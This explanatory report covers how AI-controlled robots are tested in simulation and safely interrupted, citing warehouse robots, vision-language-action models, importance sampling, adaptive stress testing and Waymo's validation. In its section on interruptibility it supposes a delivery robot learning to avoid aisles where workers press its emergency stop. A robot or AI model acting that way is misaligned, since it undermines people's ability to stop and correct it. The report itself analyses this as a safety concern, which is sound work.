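# Simulation testing and safe interruption of AI-controlled robots: methods and limits

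## What an AI-controlled robot is and why its errors are hard to undo

Embodied AI usually refers to AI systems that sense the physical world and act on it through a machine, in a continuous loop. The machine may be a factory arm, a wheeled cart, a humanoid or a driverless car. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe these systems as combining the bodies of industrial robots, which have little autonomy, with the autonomy of software agents. They also concede that the term is partly marketing. Engineers have worked on robot safety for decades, and much of that work still applies. But a trained neural network now often determines how the robot moves, and its designers cannot list in advance what it will do in every situation.

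Much of the safety case for such a robot, which is the structured argument, supported by evidence, that it is acceptably safe for a stated use, depends on two safeguards. The first is simulation, in which engineers test the robot's actions in a computer model before the robot performs them in the world. The second is interruption, in which a person or an independent device can stop the robot. Both have counterparts in ordinary software, where they tend to work better.

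### A robot in a warehouse

One example of an AI-controlled robot is a wheeled machine that carries boxes from storage shelves to a packing station, along aisles where people also walk. Its cameras and laser scanners measure the surroundings, and sensors on its wheels measure its own motion. Its computer uses these readings to estimate where the robot and the people are. It then selects a movement, such as slowing down and steering left around a worker crouching at a shelf, and the motors carry it out. By then the robot has moved and the worker may have stood up, so the next readings differ partly because of the robot's own movement. The robot repeats this loop many times a second until it delivers the boxes or something stops it.

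The rule that turns what the robot senses into its next movement is the policy, usually a trained neural network. In symbols:

$$a_t = \pi(o_t, \ell), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $o_t$ is the sensor data at time $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction ("take these to packing") and $a_t$ is the movement command. The true state of the warehouse is $s_t$, and $w_t$ stands for everything outside the robot's control, such as a person's next step. The function $f$ describes how the physical world changes from one state to the next. The policy receives $o_t$, not $s_t$, and nobody has an exact model of $f$. A rollout is one complete run of this loop on a task, in a simulator or in reality.

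A robot's safety depends partly on how fast the loop runs. The European ILIAD project, which ended in 2021, developed driverless forklift trucks for warehouses shared with people. *The ILIAD Safety Stack*, by Molina, Mannucci and colleagues, reports that the trucks updated their estimates of where people were about nine times a second, out to a range of 13 metres, and drove at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Between updates, a truck therefore moved at most about three centimetres, while a person walking at a normal 1.4 metres per second moved about sixteen.

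### Which parts are learned

For a long time engineers built the loop from separate modules for perception, planning and control, and wrote or tuned each one by hand. A learned model can now replace the perception or planning module. In perception, it turns pixels into a description such as "person, two metres ahead, walking left". In planning, it breaks an instruction into steps and picks a route. A single network can also replace both modules and output the movements directly. If it does this from camera images and a written or spoken instruction, it is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

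*The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the nonprofit Physical AI Safety Institute, describes a common way to make a VLA. Developers start with a model already trained on images and text. They reassign the least-used tokens (word fragments) in its vocabulary to represent movements. Then they train it further on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control, together with the camera images and task descriptions. The finished model outputs movement tokens where the original model output words. VLAs are no longer confined to laboratories. In *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, Constantin (2026) reported a VLA running in working warehouses.

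Many recent designs split the job again. *NebulaVLA* (2026) pairs a planner that runs about ten times a second with an action controller that runs about twenty times a second. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) points out that if the controller also has access to the images and the instruction, nothing in ordinary training forces it to base its actions on the plan. A supervisor who approves the plan ("go round by aisle six") has therefore not necessarily approved the movement that follows.

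VLAs also tend to output movements in batches, or "chunks", as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recommends. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, explains that a longer chunk keeps the robot moving while the model computes the next one, but commits it to predictions from an older picture of the scene. If the worker steps into the aisle just after the camera captures a frame, the rest of the chunk won't reflect that.

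Motor control and the safety controller usually stay conventional. Motor control needs a fresh input before a fixed deadline, whereas a large network takes a variable time to answer. The safety controller limits or cuts the motion when it detects danger, whatever the policy has asked for. *Physical AI* keeps the roles of policy and safety layer separate: the policy proposes an action, and the safety layer determines whether the robot may carry it out now. In the ILIAD trucks, for example, the lowest layer was a safety-certified laser scanner connected to the vehicle through relays. Any reading at 0.4 metres or less cut the power to the motors and applied a disk brake. This stop did not depend on the learned components, which were mostly in higher layers. Further layers capped the truck's speed using data on human injuries, predicted how a truck and a person were about to pass each other,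 projected the truck's intended direction onto the floor, and planned routes from learned patterns of foot traffic.

Stopping when a person comes near is a safety function, meaning that its failure would raise the risk of injury. ABB refines this function by varying the size of the scanner's protective zone with the vehicle's speed and load.

Detecting a person who stands upright in front of a robot's laser scanner is a nearly solved problem, but MiR's *General safety precautions*, manual text for a commercial warehouse robot, lists many exceptions. The laser scanners are the only safety-rated sensors, and they measure in a single plane. The robot cannot reliably detect glass walls, descending stairs, overhangs above the scanner or pallets below it, and it may drive over someone's feet. Customers can mark "forbidden zones" on the robot's map, but MiR tells them to put up physical barriers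 and not to rely on the zones for safety, because a robot that has misjudged its own position can drive into a forbidden zone.

The scanner cannot detect a different kind of mistake. If the robot sets its boxes down across a fire exit without coming near anyone, it triggers no protective zone. Whether a movement makes sense in context depends on the learned layers, and conventional safety equipment does little to check it.

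### Trying, holding and undoing an action

By contrast, when a software agent manages the same warehouse's stock database, an engineer can copy the database before the agent changes ten thousand records and run the change on the copy. The copy is exact because the original is data. The engineer can also hold the change for an hour while a colleague reviews it, provided the records stay locked. If the change turns out to be wrong, the engineer can restore last night's backup.

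For the robot, the trial run has to take place in a simulator, which replaces $f$ with an approximation and the warehouse's true state with a guess. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the robot's behavior in the simulator and its behavior in the world. This gap matters because the outcome of an action depends on details that may not have been measured. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) argues that identical actions can have drastically different consequences in different physical states. For example, a braking command that stops the robot neatly on dry concrete may send the top box into the aisle if the floor is dusty and the load is badly stacked.

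Reviewing a robot's movements before it makes them is difficult because the scene keeps changing. If a supervisor takes ten seconds to approve a manoeuvre, a person at walking pace covers 14 metres in that time, which is beyond the range at which the ILIAD trucks could detect people. The approval would then be based on an outdated view of the scene. The robot can stand still while it waits, and in a warehouse this is often the right thing to do, but standing still also has physical consequences.

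*Physical AI* observes that physical systems generally lack an exact and easy reset. Restoring an earlier version of the software does not repair physical damage or recover a spilled sample. Finding out whether there is anything to undo also takes work. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot control system modelled on the agents that write computer code. It found that robots lack two things those agents have: access to the complete state of what they are working on, and a code that reports whether each command succeeded. A robot that closes its gripper must work out from its sensors whether it is holding the cup. So if the warehouse robot delivers its boxes but the confirmation is lost on the network, and the order is repeated, the robot may push a second load into the first.

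Wang and colleagues conclude that checks must come before the action. In their system, a fixed routine that the AI model cannot skip takes a new measurement of the free space around the robot before its base moves, and can then shorten or block the movement. This routine is a simple safety filter, a component that checks a proposed action against a prediction while the robot runs, and changes or blocks the action if it could lead to harm.

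Software agents can also make errors that are hard to undo, such as sending a payment or an email to the wrong person. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) treats web agents and robots together for this reason, and recommends that both simulate before acting and that a verifier approve any irreversible command. Many physical errors are easy to correct. If a robot leaves a box in the wrong aisle, it can move the box in one extra trip. But the errors that a safety case focuses on most, such as injuries, can't be corrected this way.

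### Estimates, not guarantees

These differences support the argument that safety methods for digital AI do not transfer intact to robots. Those methods rely on sandboxes, dry runs, faithful logs and rollback, which digital safety work can usually take for granted. Each has a physical counterpart, but the counterpart provides an estimate rather than a guarantee. A simulator estimates what the world would do. A robot's log records its software's picture of the world, which may be wrong. A safety filter acts on the perceived positions of people, so even a filter that works correctly will not protect a crouching worker whom the perception system misses. By the same argument, the older methods of control engineering do not transfer intact either, because their proofs typically assume a reliable measurement of the state, which a learned perception model may not supply.

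Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research organisation for robot safety, take a similar but more cautious position. They write that giving AI a physical body may make rollback, sandboxing and shut-off much harder, and that the effects on safety are largely unknown.

The argument seems right, but "only an estimate" is a weaker complaint than it sounds, because engineers approve bridges based on estimates. Whether an estimate is good enough depends on how large its error is, whether anyone knows how large it is, and which direction it runs. A simulator that is too pessimistic wastes money, while one that is too optimistic produces missed failures, which are conditions that look harmless in simulation but make the real robot fail. The argument doesn't show that simulation and filters are useless for robots, but it does mean that someone has to measure their errors before relying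 on them, a step that users of an exact copy can skip.

People who make the argument also accept that certain findings would change their minds:

- If safe behaviour trained into the policy itself held up in the field, under unfamiliar conditions and deliberate attack, there would be less need for a separate safety layer outside the model.
- If a good safety result in simulation reliably carried over to the hardware, testing a robot would become an ordinary benchmarking problem.
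- If certifiers found a principled way to rate a learned controller, comparable to the ratings for conventional safety equipment, the gap in assurance would be a matter of engineering.
- If policies could learn from sensor data alone when the same act helps and when it harms (chest compressions can break ribs and still be correct), the remedy would be more data.

Evidence could also support the opposite conclusion, for instance if robots kept scoring well on avoiding contact but badly on judging context. The claim about simulation is probably the easiest to check, because one can run the same policy in simulation and on a real robot and compare the results.

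### Two uses of simulation and two sources of interruption

"Simulation" covers two different activities. Before release, engineers run a policy through many simulated rollouts, varying the loads, the lighting and people's behaviour, and use the results to decide whether the robot is fit for service. They can spend days on this, but they learn only about the kinds of situation that somebody thought to include. While the robot runs, a predictor can start from the actual scene, as far as the sensors have picked it up, and work out what the next movement would lead to. It may use hand-written physics or a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action. It has to finish in a fraction of a second and usually predicts only a short way ahead. The ILIAD trucks used a very simple version, which calculated the area the truck would occupy over the next two seconds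 and slowed or stopped the truck if the scanner found anything in it. At the trucks' top speed, that area extended about 60 centimetres.

A person can interrupt a robot with an emergency stop, normally started by a button, that overrides everything else the machine is doing. This works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time. A safety device, such as the laser scanner, can also start a protective stop automatically, but the scanner detects only dangers that cross its plane of measurement. Molina and colleagues left the button out of their numbered safety layers because a person has to press it, though it is mandatory on industrial vehicles. Both kinds of stop also need to work on the machine itself. PAISI expects developers to move computation onto the robot to avoid delays and lost connections, so cutting off access to a remote server, which would stop many chatbots,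 may not stop a robot.

A stop is useful only if it ends in a safe state, a condition the robot can reach and hold without endangering anyone. For a cart on a level floor, this usually means standing still with the brakes on. But *Physical AI* notes that a gripper holding a load may have to keep squeezing, and that an arm holding itself up against gravity may need controlled braking, since it could drop if the power went off.

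Interruptibility is the broader property that people or devices can stop or override a system at any time and that the system does not act to prevent this. The ability to stop a robot depends largely on hardware such as relays and brakes, but whether the robot avoids being stopped depends on what its policy has learned. For example, a robot rewarded only for completed deliveries might learn to avoid an aisle where workers often press its emergency stop button, even if the button works.

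## How robots are tested in simulation before deployment

Simulated testing follows much the same steps for a factory arm and a driverless car. The developers build a scene and a model of the robot, choose what will vary between runs, run the policy, score each run and search for failures. Their choices at each step determine what the overall score measures.

### One campaign, step by step

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) tested simulated robot arms that pick up an object and put it elsewhere, a common factory job. The scene, built in NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Sim, is a work surface with an object and up to five obstacles. The main robot model is a Franka Panda, a seven-jointed arm with a two-fingered gripper. The simulator recalculates the physics 60 times a second, and the controller sends a command 20 times a second.

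Kim then chose eight parameters to vary. Friction ranged from 0.05, roughly as slippery as ice, to 1.2, and the object's mass ranged from 50 grams to 2 kilograms. The other six were the object's size, shape, balance and position, the number of obstacles, and the error in the arm's joint positions. Lighting, camera angle and table texture could also change. Tests of a robot that works among people would also have to vary where those people stand and how they move, which Kim's eight parameters don't include.

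Simulation tests should use the same version of the policy that will run on the robot. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners at nine companies that work on driverless cars. One practitioner reported that a model can behave differently after engineers convert and shrink it to fit the vehicle's computer.

In Kim's campaign, a run succeeds if the object comes to rest within three centimetres of its target. It fails if the gripper misses the object or drops it, if the arm hits something else, or if 15 seconds pass. To be ready for deployment, a policy must succeed in at least 92% of runs, drop the object in no more than 3% and never collide. It must also stay close to a reference controller on speed and missed grasps.

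Kim requires a policy to meet all these limits at once, which is sensible because a combined score can reward a robot for doing very little. On Kim's own combined score, out of 100, one model got 49 despite missing the object in all 68 of its test scenarios, largely because it never collided with anything. A scripted controller that succeeded in all 68 got 76.

### Where the scene comes from

Kim's scene uses hand-built physics. Engineers place the shapes and assign each one a mass and a friction value, and a physics engine calculates what happens when they touch. The tester can set every quantity, so it is easy to test what happens as friction falls. The drawbacks are that the scene takes work to build and contains only what somebody put into it.

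Another approach is to reconstruct the scene from video of a real place. Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, automated this for recordings of robot arms at work:

1. Software finds where the camera stood by rendering a model of the arm and adjusting the viewpoint until the picture matches the video.
2. Gemini, Google's vision-language model, picks out the objects, and another model turns each cropped image into a textured 3D shape.
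3. A depth estimate, scaled against the known dimensions of the arm, gives each object's position and size.
4. Gemini guesses the objects' materials and physical properties from the image.
5. An image-editing model fills in the background behind the robot and the objects.
6. The software tunes the simulated motors until the arm follows the path in the recording.

Jangir and colleagues built about a hundred scenes this way and ran six VLAs in them. They also changed the backgrounds, the colours and the positions of the objects. A vision-language model rated how far each run had progressed, and crowdworkers compared 8,749 pairs of videos. Jangir and colleagues ranked the policies from these comparisons by giving each policy $i$ a score $\theta_i$, chosen so that the probability of people preferring policy $i$ to policy $j$ is $\theta_i/(\theta_i+\theta_j)$. The automatic ratings put the six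 policies in the same order. All six did worse when the background or the object positions changed. The policies also scored much higher on four scenes from an older benchmark than on 70 new scenes from the same source of recordings, which suggests that testing on a small set of scenes can overstate how well a policy performs.

This method works well for ranking policies and finding what distracts them. It provides weaker evidence of safety, because Gemini has to estimate an object's weight from video, where a full carton and an empty one look the same. Jangir and colleagues acknowledge that simulators still don't model fine contact well, such as plugging in a charger. The crowdworkers also judged which robot did the task better, which may not be the robot less likely to hurt someone.

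Developers of driverless cars can also replay drives recorded by their own fleets, with new software controlling the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that replay alone isn't enough because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the car. If the new software brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded car behind it may drive through it. In a closed-loop simulation, the other road users react. This is more realistic, but their behaviour is then also simulated by a model, which can be wrong.

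Camera images cause a similar difficulty when the simulated car leaves the recorded route, because no camera has recorded the street from its new position and a pure reconstruction breaks down. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model that generates the missing camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data. Engineers can use it to replay a drive at night or in snow, change the road layout, or add other vehicles. It can also produce scenes the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. It is hard to check how realistic such scenes are, since there may be no real recording to compare them with. An engineer whom Song and colleagues interviewed also complained that the realism of simulated images and laser data in general is hard to check.

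### Random sampling and boundary-focused sampling

Once a scene is ready, testers have to decide which conditions to run. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A method that works well for one task may be useless for another.

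Random sampling is the simplest method. Kim's first stage used a version that spreads the runs evenly over the range of each parameter, with 20,000 runs split equally between the Franka arm and a UR5e, an arm with a suction gripper. The Franka succeeded in 33.3% of runs and the UR5e in 74.3%, but the UR5e's test was easier because friction and object size did not vary.

Kim's runs gave extreme conditions as much weight as ordinary ones, but a real production line handles mostly the same few products, so neither figure is a failure rate for a factory. On the Franka, scripted control succeeded in a third of the random runs and in all 68 fixed scenarios, so a success rate means little without a description of the test conditions.

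Random sampling also uses many runs on conditions where the outcome is obvious. Kim's second stage used boundary-focused sampling, which concentrates on the region between success and failure. Kim divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten slices, kept the range where the success rate was between 30% and 70%, and ran 10,000 more Franka trials there. The two stages together took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

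From the Franka runs, Kim fitted a formula for the friction $\mu^*$ at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass $m$ kilograms:

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}$$

The formula gives about 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object, although Kim's text gives 0.62 for the latter, so the formula needs checking before anyone uses it as an operating limit. The type of failure also changes with friction, as the arm mostly runs out of time when friction is low and mostly hits obstacles at the highest friction values.

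Kim measured the benefit of the second stage with the AUC, the chance that a risk model gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would score 0.5. The AUC rose from 0.754 to 0.780, a small gain. Some of it may come from having more data, because Kim reports the same 0.754 for the first stage alone and for a uniform campaign of twice the size.

Kim lists several limits. The boundaries hold only for the simulator, and a campaign of 500 runs on a real arm is still planned. The study covers a single task and varies mass and size independently, although larger objects tend to be heavier. The risk model is too simple to capture complicated interactions. Perhaps more important, both sampling stages tested a scripted controller, which fails when the task is physically too hard for it. A learned policy may also fail because of visual details such as the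 tablecloth, so its boundary may be much less regular.

Kim ran seven VLA models on the 68 fixed scenarios, and all of them scored zero. One was NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, which had succeeded in 97.65% of runs on LIBERO, a benchmark that uses another simulator. Kim takes this as evidence that benchmark scores don't predict readiness for industry. That may be true, but a faulty connection between the models and the simulator could also explain the zero scores, which included failures in some of the easiest scenes. For example, GR00T takes two camera views, but Kim describes a server that supplied one screen capture. The scripted controller's perfect score doesn't rule out such a fault, since a script can presumably work without the camera.

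### Importance sampling

Failures that matter for safety are often too rare to measure efficiently by random sampling. Suppose a warehouse robot drops its load on someone only when five conditions coincide: a dusty floor, a top-heavy load, worn brakes, dim light and a person stepping out from behind a shelf. If each occurs in one in ten randomly sampled runs, independently of the others, all five coincide about once in 100,000 runs. Estimating the failure rate to within roughly 10% requires about 100 failures, and therefore about 10 million runs. At ten seconds a run, this would take one computer more than three years.

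Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions more common and then corrects for having done so. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) gives the standard weight, $p/q$, and the estimate of the failure probability is then:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\; w(x_i), \qquad w(x_i) = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

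Here $x_i$ is the set of conditions in run $i$, $p$ is their natural probability, and $q$ is the probability with which the testers sample them. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if the run fails and zero if it doesn't.

In the warehouse, the testers could make each of the five conditions occur in about 63% of runs. All five then occur together in about one run in ten, so 1,000 runs produce about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 1/100,000 divided by 1/10, or 1/10,000. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives 1 in 100,000. This matches the earlier estimate, with about the same precision, and takes under three hours.

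The method depends on the natural probabilities, which someone has to supply. If each condition is present in one run in five, the true failure rate is 32 times the estimate. If top-heavy loads and dim light always occur together, because those loads go out only on the night shift, the true rate is ten times the estimate. More simulated runs make the estimate more precise but can't reveal either mistake, because $p$ is an input to the calculation.

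A poor choice of $q$ can also distort the estimate. Suppose the robot has a second type of failure, equally common in real conditions, that happens when low sun blinds its camera. Because the testers made most runs dim, this failure occurs in only one in 100 million of their runs. They will almost certainly miss it and report half the true failure rate. If it did occur, that single run would have a weight of 1,000 and would push the estimated failure probability to about 100%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

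Drawing some of the runs from the natural distribution partly solves this problem. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses this technique to keep the weights bounded. If half the runs are drawn this way, no weight can exceed two. This makes the estimate more stable, but the failure in low sun would still appear only about once in 200,000 runs.

Simulation cannot reveal hazards that the simulator does not model. For example, loose pallet wrap can wind round a robot's wheel. If the simulator contains no pallet wrap, this failure has probability zero under both the original distribution $p$ and the sampling distribution $q$, so reweighting the samples cannot account for it.

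### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling works best when the testers already have some idea of where the failures are. Adaptive stress testing looks for them. As *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes it, a reinforcement-learning agent controls the robot's surroundings and tries to make the robot fail. At each step the agent chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a person's next movement. The simulator moves forward one step and returns how probable the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. The agent earns reward for failures and for choosing probable disturbances, so over many runs it learns to cause failures by the least far-fetched route. In the formulation of *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), with $d_t$ for the disturbance, it solves:

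$$\max_{d_0,\dots,d_t} P(s_0, d_0, \dots, s_t, d_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_t \in E$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the simulation and $E$ is the set of failure states.

Without the probability term, the agent could cause a failure by making a worker dive under the wheels. With the term, if that dive has a probability of one in 100 million, the agent should prefer a sequence of three smaller events: the scanner misses one reading, the worker hesitates and the floor is dusty. If these events are independent and each has a probability of one in 50, the sequence has a probability of one in 125,000. Developers can learn more from this failure because it is more likely to happen.

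Adaptive stress testing treats the robot's software as a black box, which suits neural networks. Its main drawback is that it needs many simulation runs. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, reduced the number of runs needed in a detailed simulator by first finding failures in a crude, fast one.

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures but doesn't estimate how often the robot will fail. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that searches of this type also tend to settle on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Developers therefore have to search again after each fix, and a search that finds no failures may have missed some.

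### Training on random variation

Domain randomisation is a training method, though it resembles random testing. Developers vary friction, mass, lighting and textures at random while the policy learns, so that the policy doesn't rely on the details of one simulated scene. Kim notes that this makes policies more robust but doesn't show where the finished policy fails.

A policy can cope with random variation and still be unsafe. In the warehouse example, the five conditions coincide so rarely that the robot could fail every time they do and still succeed in 99.999% of runs. If testers sample conditions from the same ranges used in training, they also learn nothing about conditions outside those ranges. A safety test has to search deliberately for dangerous combinations and weight them by how much harm they do, instead of relying on an average success rate.

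### How Waymo uses simulation

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle with three learned components: the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic. The Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. Waymo generates better behaviour for those situations and retrains the Driver on it. The new Driver then drives in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problem has gone. By August 2026 the Critic was examining millions of road miles a week, alongside tens of billions of simulated miles.

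A release also has to pass a review. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for it, at least three of which draw on the methods above. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicles.

Simulation is used to test whether a self-driving car can avoid a collision when another road user does something surprising. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that Waymo builds these scenarios from crash data, its own driving and expert knowledge, and compares the car with a model of a sober human who never looks away from the conflict. This standard is demanding. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model driver prevented 84% of the serious injury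 risk when it replaced the road user who had to react. But the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the result measures skill and can't be read as a crash rate.

Waymo estimates its crash rate by combining real collisions and near misses with simulations of what would have happened if events had gone differently. It then compares the rate per million miles with a human benchmark. By 2020, Waymo was also re-running old driving logs with new software, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

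Another criterion covers situations with a high potential for injury, and one of its inputs is how fast Waymo is still discovering new ones. This rate is a sensible but indirect check for hazards that nobody has parameterised. The list of known types is incomplete as long as new ones keep turning up, but when they stop, either the list may be complete or the search may be failing to find the rest.

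Favarò and colleagues hold that no single criterion is sufficient, and they don't publish the numerical targets, so outsiders can't judge how strict the review is. Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the Driver might end up evaluating itself, yet the company builds the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. If that model has a blind spot, such as an unusual kind of vehicle, the simulated traffic may lack that vehicle, the Driver may mishandle it and the Critic may miss the error. Real driving is the more independent check, and Waymo maintains that no amount of simulation can replace it.

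The industry has solved neither the problem of matching simulated failures to real ones nor the separate problem of choosing what to simulate. The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed keep adding scenarios from road data and generative models, but none reported an established method for telling when they have enough.

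## How well simulated results predict real ones

A simulated test helps with a release decision only if the real robot tends to do what the simulated one did. In paired studies, researchers run a policy on the same task in a simulator and on hardware and compare the results. Most of the studies below use tabletop robot arms and test whether policies rank in the same order in simulation as on hardware. For safety, it matters more whether the simulator finds the conditions that make the real robot fail, but there is less evidence on that.

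### The parts of the gap

The phrase "sim-to-real gap" can mean two things, which Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, keep apart. The reality gap is the difference between the two environments, in how things move and what the sensors report. The performance gap is the difference in how well one policy does in each of them:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

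Here $J$ is the expected performance of the policy $\pi$. A simulator that shows the wrong floor colour has a reality gap, but this gap won't affect a policy that steers by laser scanner alone. A small error in simulated friction, however, can ruin a policy that relies on sliding objects into place. Policies trained in simulation can also score well there by exploiting the simulator's errors.

Engineers can measure the reality gap directly by recording the commands sent to a real robot, feeding them to the simulated robot, and averaging the squared distance between the two robots' paths. This method needs no new runs on hardware, but it covers only the situations in the recording.

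Contact and friction cause much of the gap between simulated and real results. When a gripper closes on a carton, the cardboard bends, friction changes with the speed of sliding, and the surfaces may stick, slip or separate from one moment to the next. To run fast enough, simulators replace this with single points of contact, simplified friction laws or small springs, so a grasp that holds in the simulator may slip in reality. Better measurements only partly solve this. If a box moves sluggishly when a robot pushes it, the box may be heavy or the floor may be rough, and a recording of the motion fits both explanations.

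Most simulators also assume that a motor delivers the commanded force at once. Real motors lag behind their commands, gears have play, and the power electronics add a delay of hundreds of microseconds. The manufacturer's motor software also applies filters and limits that customers usually can't inspect. As a battery drains, its voltage falls and the motors lose torque, so a cart that gets out of someone's way on a full battery may be too slow on a low one.

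Sensor noise is easy to add to a simulator but hard to make realistic. Many simulators add independent random errors of a fixed size, whereas real errors depend on the scene and tend to persist from one reading to the next. A depth camera, for example, loses data along the edges of objects. Rendering, the production of simulated camera images, leaves out effects such as lens flare and the distortion that some cameras produce when they move. Laser scanners are difficult to simulate because different materials reflect the beam differently. The gap between simulated and real data is usually larger for colour images, which VLAs mainly work from, than for depth data.

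Simulated people usually walk along set paths and react to the robot in a few simple ways, while real people's behavior varies with context and is often irrational. If simulated workers always step aside, for example, a robot may learn that it never has to slow down.

Real robots often have virtual walls that they may not cross, and routines that bring them gently to a stop if the network connection fails. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, developers often leave the virtual walls out of the simulator and almost never model the stopping routines. A policy may therefore pass simulated testing without ever being interrupted by these safeguards, and it may react badly when they interrupt it on a real robot.

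The review doesn't rank these parts by difficulty, though it lists contact, deformation, varying materials and realistic rendering among the open challenges. Actuator delay is probably the easiest, because an engineer can measure it on a bench and enter the result. Human behaviour is probably the hardest, because no equation describes it even approximately and nobody should run the experiments that would show how people react to a robot about to hit them.

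The part of a simulation that is hardest to model isn't always the one that causes the most error. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a real robot arm but fed its policy simulated camera images, which separated errors in the images from errors in the physics. They concluded that the images caused most of their simulator's error, through details as small as missing shadows between objects. Their tasks involved rigid objects on a table, so the result may not apply to cloth, liquids or people.

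### Three ways to score a simulator

Suppose researchers test $N$ policies, and policy $i$ succeeds in a share $x_i$ of its simulated runs and a share $y_i$ of its real ones. The Pearson correlation coefficient measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i}(y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. The line doesn't have to be the one on which simulated and real rates are equal. If three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated runs but in 60%, 50% and 40% of real ones, $r$ is exactly 1, and every simulated rate is 30 points too high.

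Other measures look only at the order of the policies. Spearman's coefficient, $\rho$, applies the same formula to their ranks. It penalises a swap between two nearly equal policies as much as a swap between two neighbours in the ranking that are far apart in quality, so researchers often add the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|y_i-y_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(x_i<x_j)\neq(y_i<y_j)\big]$$

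Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes, for each policy, the largest difference in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences. In the example, MMRV is zero because the simulator ranked the policies correctly. If it had swapped the best two, whose real results differ by 10 points, MMRV would be 0.067, the average of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.

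Precision and recall compare conditions instead of policies. The tester runs one policy under many conditions, such as different loads or lighting, and notes for each whether it fails in the simulator and on the robot. Precision is the share of simulated failures that also happen on the robot. Recall is the share of the robot's failures that the simulator found:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

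$TP$ counts the failures that happen in both, $FP$ the false alarms, and $FN$ the missed failures.

### Paired studies of robot arms

SIMPLER, a 2024 benchmark, was an early success for this kind of testing. Its developers placed real photographs behind the simulated robot and checked the results in more than 1,500 paired evaluations. Jain and colleagues point out that a fixed photograph doesn't work when the camera moves, so the method can't be used for most recent VLAs, which rely on a camera on the robot's wrist.

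*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), published in June, compared SIMPLER with two newer simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. The study used five VLAs and up to nine tabletop tasks, such as picking up objects and opening drawers. It also changed the conditions in four ways: the appearance of the scene, the positions of objects, the wording of the instruction, and the object itself. For each combination there were 20 simulated and 5 real rollouts, and in total there were 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real ones. The agreement with reality, averaged over the kinds of change, was as follows:

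| Simulator | Spearman $\rho$ | Pearson $r$ | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after fine-tuning the policies | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.015 |

The averages hide large differences between simulators and between kinds of change. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real tests when the wording changed, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when the appearance changed. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects lowered performance most, followed by new positions. REALM reproduced the real order of all four kinds of change, SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects, and in VLA-Arena new positions lowered performance most. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena might therefore concentrate on new positions when unfamiliar objects are the larger problem.

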